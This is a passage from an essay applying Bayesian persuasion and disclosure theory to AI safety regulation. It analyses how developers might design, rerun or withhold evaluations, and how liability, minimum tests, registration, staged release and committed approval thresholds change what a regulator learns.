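Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of K hold much more widely. First, when the regulator takes the action that the developer likes least, it is certain that the action is right, because every model that fails K is dangerous. Second, when the regulator approves, it is indifferent between approving and rejecting. If some safe models failed, the developer could pass them instead, which would make a pass more convincing and so allow a larger number of dangerous models to pass too. If AI developers chose tests this way, their evaluations would almost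 never flag a safe model, and a pass would be only just enough to justify approval.

The developer's best test also depends on the regulator's prior probability that the model is safe. At a prior of 0.3, the best test passes about 5% of dangerous models. At 0.8, it passes 44% of them. At 0.95, the regulator would approve the model without any evidence, so a developer who is free to choose has no reason to run a test.

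Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender isn't fully committed and may withhold its result, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports. They also prove that a sender can never gain more from any other form of communication than from commitment. A regulator that updates correctly will therefore approve at most two-thirds of the time in the running example, whatever the rules on withholding. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse the harder case, where a developer can run tests the regulator doesn't know about, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*.

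### Permitting better tests

In practice, a developer can run tests only up to some quality. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) models this limit by letting the sender choose only a given test or any garbling of it. A developer could garble a scored evaluation by reporting only pass or fail and setting the pass mark low.

If S is the ceiling, the developer can do better than S itself. A pass on S gives a posterior of 0.96, and the regulator needs only 0.9, so the developer randomly turns about 11% of fails into passes, which lowers the posterior after a pass to exactly 0.9. If the more lenient test L is the ceiling, the developer cannot reach 0.9, because L's highest posterior is 0.82 and garbling only pulls posteriors closer together. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) describes a sender in the same position, whose best available test does not meet the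 receiver's minimum standard, so no less informative test meets it either.

| Best permitted test | Developer's chance of approval | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.61 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 0.67 | 0 |

Making a more accurate test available helps only the developer. Ichihashi proves that, for any number of states, if the receiver has two options and the sender prefers the same one in every state, the receiver is always exactly as well off as it would be with no information. The developer uses all of a better test's extra accuracy to get more models approved. Progress in evaluation science would therefore not help a regulator that let developers choose how much of it to use.

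With more than two states, raising the ceiling can hurt the regulator. One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states, which we can restate as a model being sound, risky or disastrous. Releasing a sound model is worth 1 to both the developer and the regulator, and releasing a disastrous one is worth −1 to both. Releasing a risky model is worth 1 to the developer but −1 to the regulator.

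If the best permitted test reveals only whether a model is sound, the developer reports its result honestly. The developer wants risky models approved, but it can't tell them from disastrous ones, and passing both at the same rate gains it nothing on average. Each side's expected payoff is 1/3. A perfect test lets the developer distinguish risky models from disastrous ones, so it passes every sound and risky model and fails the disastrous ones. A model that passes is equally likely to be sound or risky, so the regulator is just willing to approve it. The regulator's expected payoff falls to 0, while the developer's rises to 2/3.

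Ichihashi also proves that a ceiling can never help the receiver if there are only two states and the sender has a single best test. The case for restricting what developers may measure therefore depends on a middle category over which the two sides disagree. Even then, a restriction works only if the regulator knows what the categories are and can stop the developer from learning more. A regulator worried about catastrophic risk would also have other reasons to want developers to learn as much as possible about their models.

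### Requiring a minimum test

A regulator can also require a minimum test. The developer must run this test, may add any further test, and must report all the results. Tests A and B, which Blackwell's ordering could not rank, work very differently as minimum tests.

**Test A** is a garbling of K, since both pass every safe model but A passes 20% of dangerous ones, compared with 17% for K. The developer would therefore have provided at least as much information as A does without the requirement. Of 300 models, A passes the 180 safe ones and 24 dangerous ones. The developer then adds a test that catches 4 of those 24. The regulator again approves 200 models and gets a payoff of 0, so requiring A has changed nothing.

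**Test B** passes 144 of the 180 safe models and no dangerous ones, so the regulator approves these with certainty. The other 36 safe models fail along with all 120 dangerous ones, so the posterior probability that a failed model is safe is 0.23. The developer can find its best addition by evaluating the same concave function at 0.23 instead of 0.6. The added test passes all 36 remaining safe models and 4 dangerous ones, so this group is again exactly 90% safe. The regulator approves 184 models in total, and its payoff is (180 − 9 × 4) ÷ 300 = 0.48.

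| Minimum test | Dangerous models released, out of 120 | Chance of approval | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| S | 8 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| B | 4 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Perfect test | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each minimum test is worth exactly as much to the regulator as it would be without the developer's additions. When the minimum test leaves the posterior below 0.9, the developer's addition moves it to 0 or 0.9, and the regulator gains nothing from either result. When the minimum test takes the posterior above 0.9, the developer already has approval and gains nothing by adding more. So if the regulator can only approve or reject and the developer always wants approval, the regulator can choose among minimum tests by comparing what each would be worth without additions. In this example, a minimum test is useful to the regulator only if one of its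 results raises the posterior above 0.9.

The freedom to add tests still matters for safe models, because B alone would have blocked 36 of them and the developer's addition gets them all released. The addition also gets 4 dangerous models released, and for the regulator this harm exactly cancels the gain. A regulator that gave some weight to the developer's profits would therefore prefer to allow the addition.

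With two states, making the minimum test more informative always makes the outcome at least as informative as before, whatever the developer's payoff (ties aside). If a posterior from the minimum test lies under a straight piece of the concave function, the developer splits it between the two ends of that piece. If one test's posteriors are more spread out than another's before this step, they are at least as spread out as the other's after it.

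In their survey of the field, *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) explain the general idea behind minimum tests, which is that a designer of information has less influence over people who already have information of their own. They also list the assumptions that most of this literature shares: every test is feasible, using information costs nothing, there is only one designer, and the setting is static.

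The assumption that testing is free is the most doubtful of these for AI, since evaluations use skilled staff and can delay a release. Suppose the developer has time for only one test, either A or S. A pass on A isn't enough for approval, so without a requirement the developer chooses S, and the regulator gets 0.36. If the regulator requires A, the developer has no time left for S, so the regulator rejects every model and gets 0. Requiring a weak minimum test can therefore displace a better one, though it would be harmless if testing were free.

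A legal minimum can also change what the developer discloses beyond it. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, study a state between 0 and 1, which here could be a safety score. They assume that the sender's payoff depends only on the expected score and is S-shaped, rising at an increasing rate at first and at a decreasing rate later. With no minimum, the sender publishes exact scores below a cutoff and reveals only that the others are above it. A stricter minimum raises the cutoff, so the sender publishes exact scores for a larger range of low scores. Someone who expected developers to comply with the stricter rule but change nothing else would underestimate its effect.

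### Changing what the developer wants

A government can also change what approval is worth instead of restricting the tests. A flat fee on releases doesn't affect the choice of test unless it exceeds the value of release, in which case the developer gives up on release. If release is worth 1 and the fee is 0.3, the developer's payoff at posteriors of 0.9 and above falls to 0.7. The string over the graph is lower but touches the graph at the same two points, so K is still the best test.

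Liability is different because it depends on whether the model is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs the developer *L*. At a posterior *p* of 0.9 or more, its expected payoff is now

1 − *L*(1 − *p*)

which is 1 − 0.1*L* at 0.9 and still 1 at a posterior of 1. Below 0.9 the payoff is 0, as before. The developer has two candidates. With K it gets 2/3 × (1 − 0.1*L*), and with full revelation it gets 0.6. These are equal at *L* = 1.

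While *L* is below 1, the string touches the graph at 0.9, and the developer chooses K. Once *L* exceeds 1, the point at 0.9 falls below the straight line from 0 to 1, so the string touches the graph only at the two ends and the developer chooses a perfect test. This raises the regulator's payoff from 0 to 0.6. At *L* = 1 the developer is indifferent, because the liability equals the developer's gain from getting a dangerous model approved.

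So raising liability from 0 to 0.99 takes money from the developer without improving the regulator's information, but raising it slightly further solves the problem. The liability only has to exceed the developer's gain from release, not match the harm, which the regulator puts at 9.

The developer's choice depends on the liability it expects. If a court would hold it responsible for one dangerous release in five, damages must be more than five times the value of approval for the expected liability to outweigh that value. For a catastrophe, damages on that scale could be more than the company owns. The example also assumes that testing is free, so even a developer that is nearly sure its model is safe will choose the perfect test, which saves it from liability if it is wrong. If a test delayed the release, an optimistic developer might skip it.

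Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, work out in general which changes to the payoff of a sender, here the developer, lead it to reveal more. Suppose we draw a straight line between the points for any two posteriors on the graph of the old payoff. If the line is on or above the graph everywhere between them, the developer does at least as well by splitting any belief in between into those two posteriors. The new payoff is *coarsely more convex* if, for every such pair, the line drawn on its graph is also on or above the graph, and is strictly above it wherever the old line was strictly above the old graph. Roughly, this means the developer still likes every split it liked before.

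They prove that a payoff change never leads the sender to choose a strictly less informative test, whatever the prior, if and only if it makes the payoff coarsely more convex. This guarantee is weak because it may be impossible to rank the new test against the old one. With two states, such a change always leads to a test at least as informative as the old one. In the running example, raising *L* makes the developer's payoff coarsely more convex as long as *L* stays below 10, where the developer's payoffs would equal the regulator's. Increasing liability within that range therefore never reduces what the regulator learns, although most increases leave it unchanged.

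With more than two states, a developer whose payoff becomes coarsely more convex can reveal more about some models and less about others. Curello and Sinander construct such a case for a sender that cares only about the expected state. If the state is again a safety score, the developer starts with a payoff that has two humps, and its best test reveals only whether the score is above, say, 0.6. When its payoff changes so that it gains more from revealing low scores, it publishes every score below 0.4 exactly and groups all the others together. The regulator learns much more about the worst models but can no longer tell a score of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

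To rule out such cases, the original payoff must have what Curello and Sinander call the *crater property*. It concerns payoffs with a valley between two humps, and requires that tangents drawn to the humps on either side cross on or below the graph. Loosely, the valley has to be wide and shallow with steep sides. S-shaped payoffs qualify automatically because they have no such valley. If the original payoff has the property, every coarsely more convex payoff leads to a more informative test. If it doesn't, some coarsely more convex payoff and some prior will break the result. (With more than two states, "more informative" here means better for every decision-maker that cares only about the expected state, which is a weaker requirement than Blackwell's.)

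Predictions are harder still when the sender's payoff depends on more than one feature of the receiver's beliefs, as it would if a regulator weighed expected biological risk and expected cyber risk separately. Curello and Sinander prove that the general result then holds only in trivial cases, when the sender's original payoff is either concave, so the sender reveals nothing, or convex, so the sender reveals everything. A government that raised liability for both risks could not be sure from the theory alone that developers would choose more informative tests.

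It is tempting to summarise all this by saying that information improves as the two sides' interests come closer together. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it can go either way. Liability brings the developer closer to the regulator and produces more information. But suppose the regulator moves towards the developer and comes to think that a dangerous release costs 3 instead of 9. Its approval threshold falls to 0.75, and the developer's best test now passes half of all dangerous models. (A regulator that could bind itself to a threshold above the one its payoffs justify would push the developer in the opposite direction.)

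The choice of test also depends on the kind of disagreement. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbying group commissions a study for a politician who will set policy at her best estimate of what is right. The lobby's ideal policy is a weighted average of the right policy and some fixed extreme. If the right policy has more than half the weight, the lobby commissions a fully revealing study, and if it has less than half, the lobby commissions none. The choice doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed policy is, because the loss it causes is the same on average however much the study reveals. The lobby never commissions a slanted study in this example, although industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where slanted studies do benefit a lobby, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobby may be unable to commit to reporting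 honestly, or its preferences may differ from those in the example.

Small differences in what the developer wants can matter more when approvals are scarce. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, consider a sender that prefers the receiver's action to fit the state. They prove that with two states, and under mild conditions, a receiver does at least as well when it can take the sender's favoured action less often. In the running example, a liability of 0.5 is too small to move the developer from K. But if the regulator could approve only 60% of models, the developer would want every approval to go to a safe model, so it would choose the perfect test. With more than two states, they give an example in which a tighter limit leaves the receiver worse off.

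## Dealing with hidden tests and tests never run

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows which tests the developer ran and sees every result. A real developer can hide a result it dislikes or choose not to run the test. When the developer reports no result, the regulator has to decide what to infer from that.

### Reading silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains unravelling with the example of a seller of boxed apples. Customers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He cannot lie on the label, but he may leave it vague or leave it off. If the label says "at least six apples", customers infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, they infer that the box is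 empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so. Every seller with any apples therefore gains by giving the true number.

In Grossman's setting, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. If AI evaluations worked the same way, regulators could punish false claims and let developers decide what to disclose.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) presents a similar model and lists a firm and its regulator as one application. The firm discloses everything if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding. In another version, the firm reports the data most favourable to its case and withholds the rest.

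Grossman also considers products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify, and many claims about AI safety have the same problem. A warranty against breakdown can then replace disclosure. If customers dislike risk, they will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a developer's promise to pay for any harm its model causes, but in a catastrophe that promise has the same weakness as liability.

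### When a result may not exist

In Grossman's example, customers know that the seller has counted the apples. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers often withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings, because shareholders can't be sure the managers have a forecast. *From Design to Disclosure* lists this uncertainty among the known obstacles to unravelling, along with disclosure costs and overly trusting receivers.

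In the running example, suppose the developer has a conclusive test result with probability 0.7, whether or not the model is safe, and otherwise has no evidence. The developer can prove what a result was, but it cannot prove that it has none. It reports good results and withholds bad ones.

The developer reports a good result with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. It is silent the other 58% of the time, and the probability that a model is safe given silence is

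0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.58 = 0.31

Silence is bad news, since the prior was 0.6, but it isn't proof of danger. Some silent developers have safe models and no evidence.

Suppose the law requires the developer to report any result it has, and the developer complies. The regulator can then separate the 28% of cases with a bad result from the 30% with no result, where the posterior stays at 0.6. The regulator now has more information in Blackwell's sense, but whether it helps depends on the regulator's approval threshold.

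| Approval threshold | Disclosure | Chance of approval | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Voluntary | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | Compulsory | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | Voluntary | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | Compulsory | 0.72 | 0.48 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the regulator rejects every model without proof of safety, so learning why the proof is missing doesn't change its decision. At 0.5, where the loss from a wrong approval is only 1, it would like to approve untested models, because doing so gains 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06. Under voluntary disclosure it can't, because developers with bad results would present their models as untested.

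The developer also gains from compulsory disclosure at this threshold. Before it knows whether it will have a result, it would prefer the rule, because the rule raises its chance of approval from 0.42 to 0.72. Once it has a bad result, though, it would rather be able to stay silent.

When test results are conclusive, compulsory disclosure changes decisions only if the regulator's threshold is below the prior, here 0.6. A regulator with a threshold below 0.31 would approve silent developers, including those who know their models are dangerous. So compulsory disclosure is most useful to regulators that allow release by default.

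The more likely it is that the developer has a result, the more strongly silence suggests that the system is unsafe. If the probability of having a result rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the chance that the system is safe given silence falls to 0.13. If that probability is 1, the chance falls to zero, which is full unravelling. A regulator could therefore learn more from silence just by finding out which evaluations a company routinely runs.

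Unravelling can also stop partway. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the developer has a score with probability 0.7, and it wants the regulator's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. It publishes scores above some cut-off *c* and hides the rest. At the cut-off it must be indifferent, so *c* equals the average score of silent developers:

*c* = (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × *c*/100 × *c*/2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × *c*/100)

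The solution is a cutoff of about 35, which is also the score the regulator assumes when a developer publishes nothing. A developer with a score of 40 therefore publishes it. One with a score of 20 stays silent, because the regulator can't tell it apart from developers that have no score, whose models average 50.

### Running a test until it passes

A conclusive test gives the same answer every time, but a noisy one gives the developer another chance. *Selective disclosure* means running tests privately and reporting only the favourable results. Suppose a developer runs test A, which passes every safe model and 20% of dangerous ones, five times independently and reports only a pass. A dangerous model passes at least once with probability

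1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

A reported pass then implies a 0.69 chance that the model is safe, compared with 0.88 for a single run.

A regulator with a threshold of 0.8 loses 4 from a wrong approval. One honest run of A gives it an expected payoff of 0.28. If it knows that a reported pass is the best of five runs, it rejects the model and gets 0. If it treats the pass as the result of a single run, it approves two-thirds of the dangerous models and its expected payoff is about −0.48, which is worse than ignoring the test.

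If the developer fully reported the same five runs, five passes would make the regulator almost certain that the model was safe, because a dangerous model passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. At the usual threshold of 0.9, the runs would be worth nearly 0.6 with full reporting and nothing if the developer reported only a pass.

Hidden reruns weaken some tests more than others. With the stricter test S, a reported pass still justifies approval at 0.9 if the developer made up to three attempts, but not if it made four. Test B never passes a dangerous model, so a pass proves the model is safe however many times the developer ran the test. Reruns of B even help the regulator, because a safe model that fails by bad luck can pass on a later attempt. A regulator that can't count attempts therefore has a reason to prefer tests that rarely pass dangerous models, even if they often fail safe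 ones.

These figures assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one benchmark may not be. However, a developer can also vary the prompts, the scoring method or the version of the model, and each variation gives the developer another, partly independent chance of a pass.

### Private tests after a public one

A developer might commit to one public test and still run others in private. Dai and colleagues model this case. The sender publicly chooses a first experiment, and both sides see its result. The sender then learns its *capacity*, the number of further experiments it can run. It runs as many of these as it likes, one after another, and chooses which results to show the receiver, but it cannot fake them. The receiver sees neither the capacity nor any experiment the sender withholds.

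Dai and colleagues ask whether a sender that cares only about the receiver's action can still get its *commitment payoff*, the payoff it would get if it could bind itself to run no more tests. In the running example, this payoff is the two-thirds chance of approval from test K, the developer's best test when it can choose freely.

If the receiver knows the capacity, the sender gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. With a capacity of five, the sender can run five uninformative experiments and show all the results. The receiver then knows the sender has no capacity left for hidden experiments.

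The interesting case is an unknown capacity. In the paper's main example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. We can read these as rejection, limited release and full release. The regulator rejects if the probability of safety is below one-third, allows limited release if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and allows full release if it is above two-thirds.

Suppose that after the first test, the regulator believes the model is safe with probability one-half and allows limited release. A developer with a spare test can privately find out whether the model is safe. If it is, the developer shows the proof and gets full release. If not, the developer says nothing and hopes to keep the limited release. Dai and colleagues call a belief like the regulator's *non-credible*.

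A belief is *credible* if the sender could not do better by revealing any state that the belief still allows. A posterior belief of 0 is credible because no further evidence can help the developer, and one of three-quarters is credible because the developer already has full release. In this example, no belief strictly between 0 and two-thirds is credible.

Let the prior probability of safety be 1/4. With full commitment, the developer's best test produces a posterior of 0 with probability 1/4 and a posterior of 1/3 with probability 3/4. The regulator allows limited release when the posterior is 1/3, so the developer's average payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5.

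Now suppose that half of all developers can run one more test, and that they use it to look for proof of safety after a posterior of one-third. The chance that a silent developer's model is safe falls to

(1/3 × 1/2) ÷ (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3) = 0.2

This is too low for limited release, so the regulator would reject all silent developers, including those that had no further test. The developer has to choose a different strategy from the start. By the paper's formula for cases like this one, the most the developer can get in any equilibrium is about 1.31, compared with 1.5 under full commitment and 0.75 if it always revealed the truth.

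Theorem 1 generalises the example to *monotone* settings, in which the sender always prefers higher actions and higher actions suit the receiver better in higher states. If the optimal experiment leads only to credible beliefs, then for any distribution of capacities, the sender gets its commitment payoff in at least one equilibrium. If the experiment leads to at least one non-credible belief, then for some distributions of capacities, the sender falls short of that payoff by at least some fixed amount in every equilibrium.

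The proof of the second part compares senders whose capacities differ by one. The sender with the larger capacity can copy the other sender, then use the extra experiment to pick out good news at each non-credible belief. If the senders did nearly as well as under commitment, non-credible beliefs would have to occur often, and many of these one-step increases in capacity would each raise the payoff by at least some fixed amount. With enough possible capacities, the payoff would exceed its maximum, which is impossible.

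The loss therefore occurs only if the receiver is uncertain enough about the capacity. Dai and colleagues give an example in which the capacity is either zero or one and the sender still gets its commitment payoff. They also show that if one capacity is almost certain, the sender gets close to that payoff in some equilibrium.

The paper doesn't discuss AI, but it seems reasonable to infer that a developer could prove it had hidden nothing if the regulator knew how many tests it was permitted to run. For example, an outside laboratory could keep the test questions and count the attempts. A legal limit alone would not be enough, because the regulator has to believe that the developer couldn't have run more.

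Such a proof would make the developer's evidence believable but not necessarily useful. In the running example, it would let the developer get the full benefit of K, which leaves the regulator with a payoff of 0. The regulator would still need a good minimum test.

Graded approvals also leave more room for selective disclosure than a yes-or-no decision. K leads to posteriors of 0 and 0.9, and both are credible when the regulator can only approve or reject. If the regulator adds a grade above the one that a posterior of 0.9 earns, the developer could gain further from private tests. Graded approval may still be better for the regulator, because Theorem 1 concerns the sender's payoff, and a sender that loses from being unable to commit may reveal more. Dai and colleagues show that when the possible capacity has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state in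 its first experiment.

### Why a similar model gives a different answer

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, appear to find the opposite. In their model, every test is private and the receiver doesn't know how many the sender can run. The sender can nevertheless get its full commitment payoff in some equilibrium, provided that it can always run at least one test and cares only about the receiver's action. (They also cover many senders whose payoff depends on the state, if the receiver has a suitable way to punish unexpected disclosures.)

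The sender does this by repeating one test as often as it can and reporting only the best result. The receiver discounts that result, so the sender chooses a stricter test to compensate. If our developer can run a test five times, it picks one that passes every safe model and, on each run, 3.6% of dangerous ones. A regulator that assumed a single run would take a pass to mean a 0.98 chance that the model is safe. But one dangerous model in six passes at least once in five runs, so a regulator that expects five runs puts the chance at exactly 0.9. The outcome is the same as with K. A test that looks impressive may therefore be only just good enough once the regulator allows for the runs it didn't see.

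The two papers differ in what the receiver may believe after a disclosure it did not expect. In the three-action example, the regulator can deter the developer from showing proof of safety only by responding as if the model might be dangerous. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows this response because it doesn't restrict beliefs after disclosures that never happen in equilibrium. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to assign zero probability to any state the evidence rules out.

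Arieli and Stewart also analyse a version with this requirement. Their result then holds under a further condition. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, this condition is equivalent to requiring that the optimal test lead only to credible beliefs. So the papers largely agree about conclusive evidence.

AI evaluations are rarely conclusive, which makes the comparison harder. Arieli and Stewart point out that the extra requirement would have no effect if every test left at least a small probability on each state. A regulator could then suspect that a developer reporting an unexpectedly good result was hiding worse ones. The warning about graded approvals is therefore less certain to apply to AI than to products whose safety a developer can prove.

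The sender may also be unable to run any test. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender that cares only about the receiver's action can still get its commitment payoff if and only if, in every state, the best policy produces the sender's least preferred outcome with at least the probability of having no test. In the running example, K never fails a safe model, so any chance of having no test keeps the developer from getting that payoff. If that chance is 0.3, the developer's best chance of approval falls from 0.67 to 0.47. A guaranteed public test, as in the model of Dai and colleagues, removes the problem, so some developers might have their own reasons to support a registration scheme.

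### The record of trial registration

Drug and device trials show how compulsory registration and reporting work. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to report results to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law under detailed rules that took effect in 2017.

Dai and colleagues cite this record as evidence that companies conceal or delay findings. Their source, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, reports that 1,722 of 4,209 trials, or 40.9%, met the deadline. Dai and colleagues give the correct percentage but write the count as 722, omitting the first digit. By September 2019, sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of the trials, or 63.8%, on time or late.

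Much of the missing evidence probably has little to do with strategy. About half of the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied had sponsors outside industry. Companies were more likely than those sponsors to report on time, and US government bodies had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. Sponsors with few registered trials did much worse than those with many, which suggests that some lacked the staff or experience to comply. But once a trial was overdue, a company was less likely than other sponsors to report it eventually.

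The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues suggest that the apparent lack of enforcement may explain the low compliance. Enforcement is still rare. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The enforcement page in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* section lists no fine for any of the eight.

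In an analysis published in April, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be required to report them. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March. In DeVito and colleagues' 2019 data, the share without results was 36.2%, but the two analyses select trials differently, so the improvement may not be real.

Compliance looks much better among trials that companies used to get a product approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* compares trials of approved neuropsychiatric drugs that fell under the 2007 law with earlier ones. The share with results on the registry rose from 10% to 100%. Of 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 went unpublished and 7 appeared in journals with a misleading interpretation. All 6 such trials under the law were published, one with a misleading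 interpretation.

*Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* makes the same comparison for high-risk heart devices. Registration rose from 50% to 98%, and the share with results on the registry rose from 15% to 84%.

Neither comparison can isolate the effect of the law, because other things also changed over time, and both leave out products that never won approval. But the contrast with the wider record is large, which suggests that an AI test registry would work best if developers needed a complete entry before they could release a model. If the registry were backed only by fines that the regulator never imposed, the regulator would be much less certain what it means when a developer reports no result.

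### Tests that nobody runs

If the law requires a developer to report whatever its tests find, the developer may prefer not to run them, because then it has no results to report or hide.

This example again uses the three grades of release, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer, with cut-offs at one-third and two-thirds. The prior is still 0.6, so an untested model gets limited release. The only test is free and conclusive.

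Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary and the developer can't prove that it hasn't run the test. If the regulator allowed limited release after silence, the developer would test in private and show only good results, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. The regulator therefore expects the developer to have tested, treats silence as proof of danger and rejects the model. The developer runs the test, reports any good result and gets 1.8 on average, and the regulator learns the truth.

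Now suppose the law requires the developer to report any result and the regulator can rely on compliance. The regulator believes a developer that reports no test and grants it limited release, which is worth 2 to the developer. Testing would give the developer only 1.8, so it doesn't test, and the regulator learns nothing under a rule meant to increase disclosure.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument about product quality in 1985. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that could have tested cannot credibly claim ignorance, but a disclosure rule can make that claim believable. In 1994, Steven Shavell added the cost of acquiring information and showed that sellers who are free to stay silent may spend too much on it, so less testing does not always harm society.

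In 2012 Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell applied the idea to product risks. Compulsory disclosure is better for consumers if the amount of information companies have is fixed. But companies gather more information under voluntary disclosure because they can keep bad news to themselves, so either rule may be better overall. If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, the two rules have the same effect.

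How much this matters for AI depends on what happens to untested models. In the running example, the regulator rejects any model without evidence, so the developer has good reason to test even if it must disclose the results. The problem arises when the law gives untested models some access to the market. For example, if the developer can decide whether to release a model but must publish any alarming result, it has a reason to avoid tests that might produce one.

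Testing costs can make voluntary disclosure fail too. If the test in the three-grade example costs the developer more than 0.6, there is also an equilibrium in which the developer does not test and the regulator allows limited release. Testing privately would raise the developer's payoff from 2 to 2.6, a gain smaller than the cost of the test, so the regulator has no reason to suspect that the developer tested secretly.

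### What the remedies cost

Registering tests beforehand lets the regulator know which results to expect. It removes the doubt in Dye's model about whether a result exists, so the regulator can again learn something when a result isn't disclosed. With the five runs of test A, registration would turn a report worth nothing to the regulator into one worth nearly as much as perfect evidence.

The drawbacks of registration include administrative work, delay and the risk of revealing a developer's plans to competitors. Registration may also discourage exploratory tests, because the developer must account for each one before knowing whether the test is any good. A developer could get around registration by trying five tests like A in private and then registering the one its model passed. The registered pass would again imply only a 0.69 chance of safety. To prevent this, the regulator would have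 to withhold the test from the developer until registration or audit the developer's computing records.

Registration also doesn't address tests that a developer chooses not to run. Addressing those requires a duty to test, and Ezell and Bucknall include compulsory experimentation among seven kinds of policy that could counter harmful control of risk information. In the three-grade example, a duty to test combined with a duty to report restores the full-information outcome. The developer would lose 0.2 compared with staying untested, plus the cost of the test.

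A duty to test applies only to tests that the regulator can name, so it is less useful for new risks. A required test, like any minimum test, can also displace a better one. A developer can comply without trying hard to find anything, which is difficult to detect when a good evaluation depends on skill and effort. Ezell and Bucknall's other options include protecting people who report risk information. Whistleblowers could make hiding results riskier and could tell a regulator when a company had deliberately avoided a test.

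Staged release, as in the two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, requires a trial on a limited number of users before wider release. The regulator doesn't have to force anyone to run the trial, because it is also a chance to sell licences. In their model, developers sell as many licences as the limit allows, since they are more optimistic than the regulator and ignore most of the harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company choosing to limit its own rollout.

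The main drawback is harm to the public during the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues set the limit by weighing this harm against the chance of learning something, which rises with the number of users but at a decreasing rate. The running example allows a rough calculation. Full release of an untested model is worth −3 to the regulator, so a trial on a share *m* of users lowers its payoff by about 3*m*. Perfect information is worth 0.6. A trial on 1% of users is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of revealing whether the model is safe, and a trial on more than 20% of users is never worthwhile.

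This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. That assumption would be badly wrong for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one user might be enough. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator can reverse the first release. They find that if it can't, the best policy is either to allow or to forbid release at the start. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

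Guerreiro and colleagues assume that trial results are public. If the regulator instead had to rely on the developer's own incident reports, the developer could again hide evidence, and the prospect of wider release would give it a strong reason to report selectively. Staged release therefore needs trial data from a source the developer does not control, such as reports that the first users send directly to the regulator.

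## Fixing the approval rule before tests are chosen

A regulator can get developers to reveal more if, before they choose their tests, it binds itself to a stricter approval rule than it would otherwise follow. In the running example, a regulator that approves at a posterior of 0.9 gets nothing, because the developer picks a test that raises the posterior to exactly 0.9. Suppose the regulator binds itself to approve only at 0.99 or above. The developer's best test still passes every safe model, but the share *x* of dangerous models it passes must now satisfy

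0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*x*) = 0.99

so *x* is about 1.5%, down from 17%. The regulator's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.55, close to the 0.6 it would get from perfect evidence. The developer loses little, since its chance of approval only falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

The regulator gains because the developer changes its test in response to the rule. If the test stayed the same, a higher threshold would only make the regulator reject models it would rather approve.

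### Setting the threshold too high

The rule also works only if a good enough test exists. Suppose the best available test passes every safe model and 5% of dangerous ones. A pass then raises the posterior probability that a model is safe to 0.6 ÷ 0.62, or 0.968. A regulator committed to a threshold of 0.99 would reject every model and get a payoff of 0.

A threshold of 0.96 would be better for the regulator. The developer would add noise to the test until a pass gave a posterior of exactly 0.96, so 6.25% of dangerous models would pass and the regulator would get 0.375. With a threshold of 0.967, the developer could add almost no noise, and the regulator would get about 0.42.

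So the regulator needs to know how good a test can be, and the developer probably knows more about this. Suppose the regulator thinks that either a perfect test exists or the best test passes 5% of dangerous models. If it insists on perfect evidence, it gets 0.6 in the first case and nothing in the second. If it sets the threshold at 0.967, it gets about 0.42 in both. Insisting on perfect evidence is better only if the regulator is at least 70% sure that a perfect test exists.

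### Punishing any test but the best

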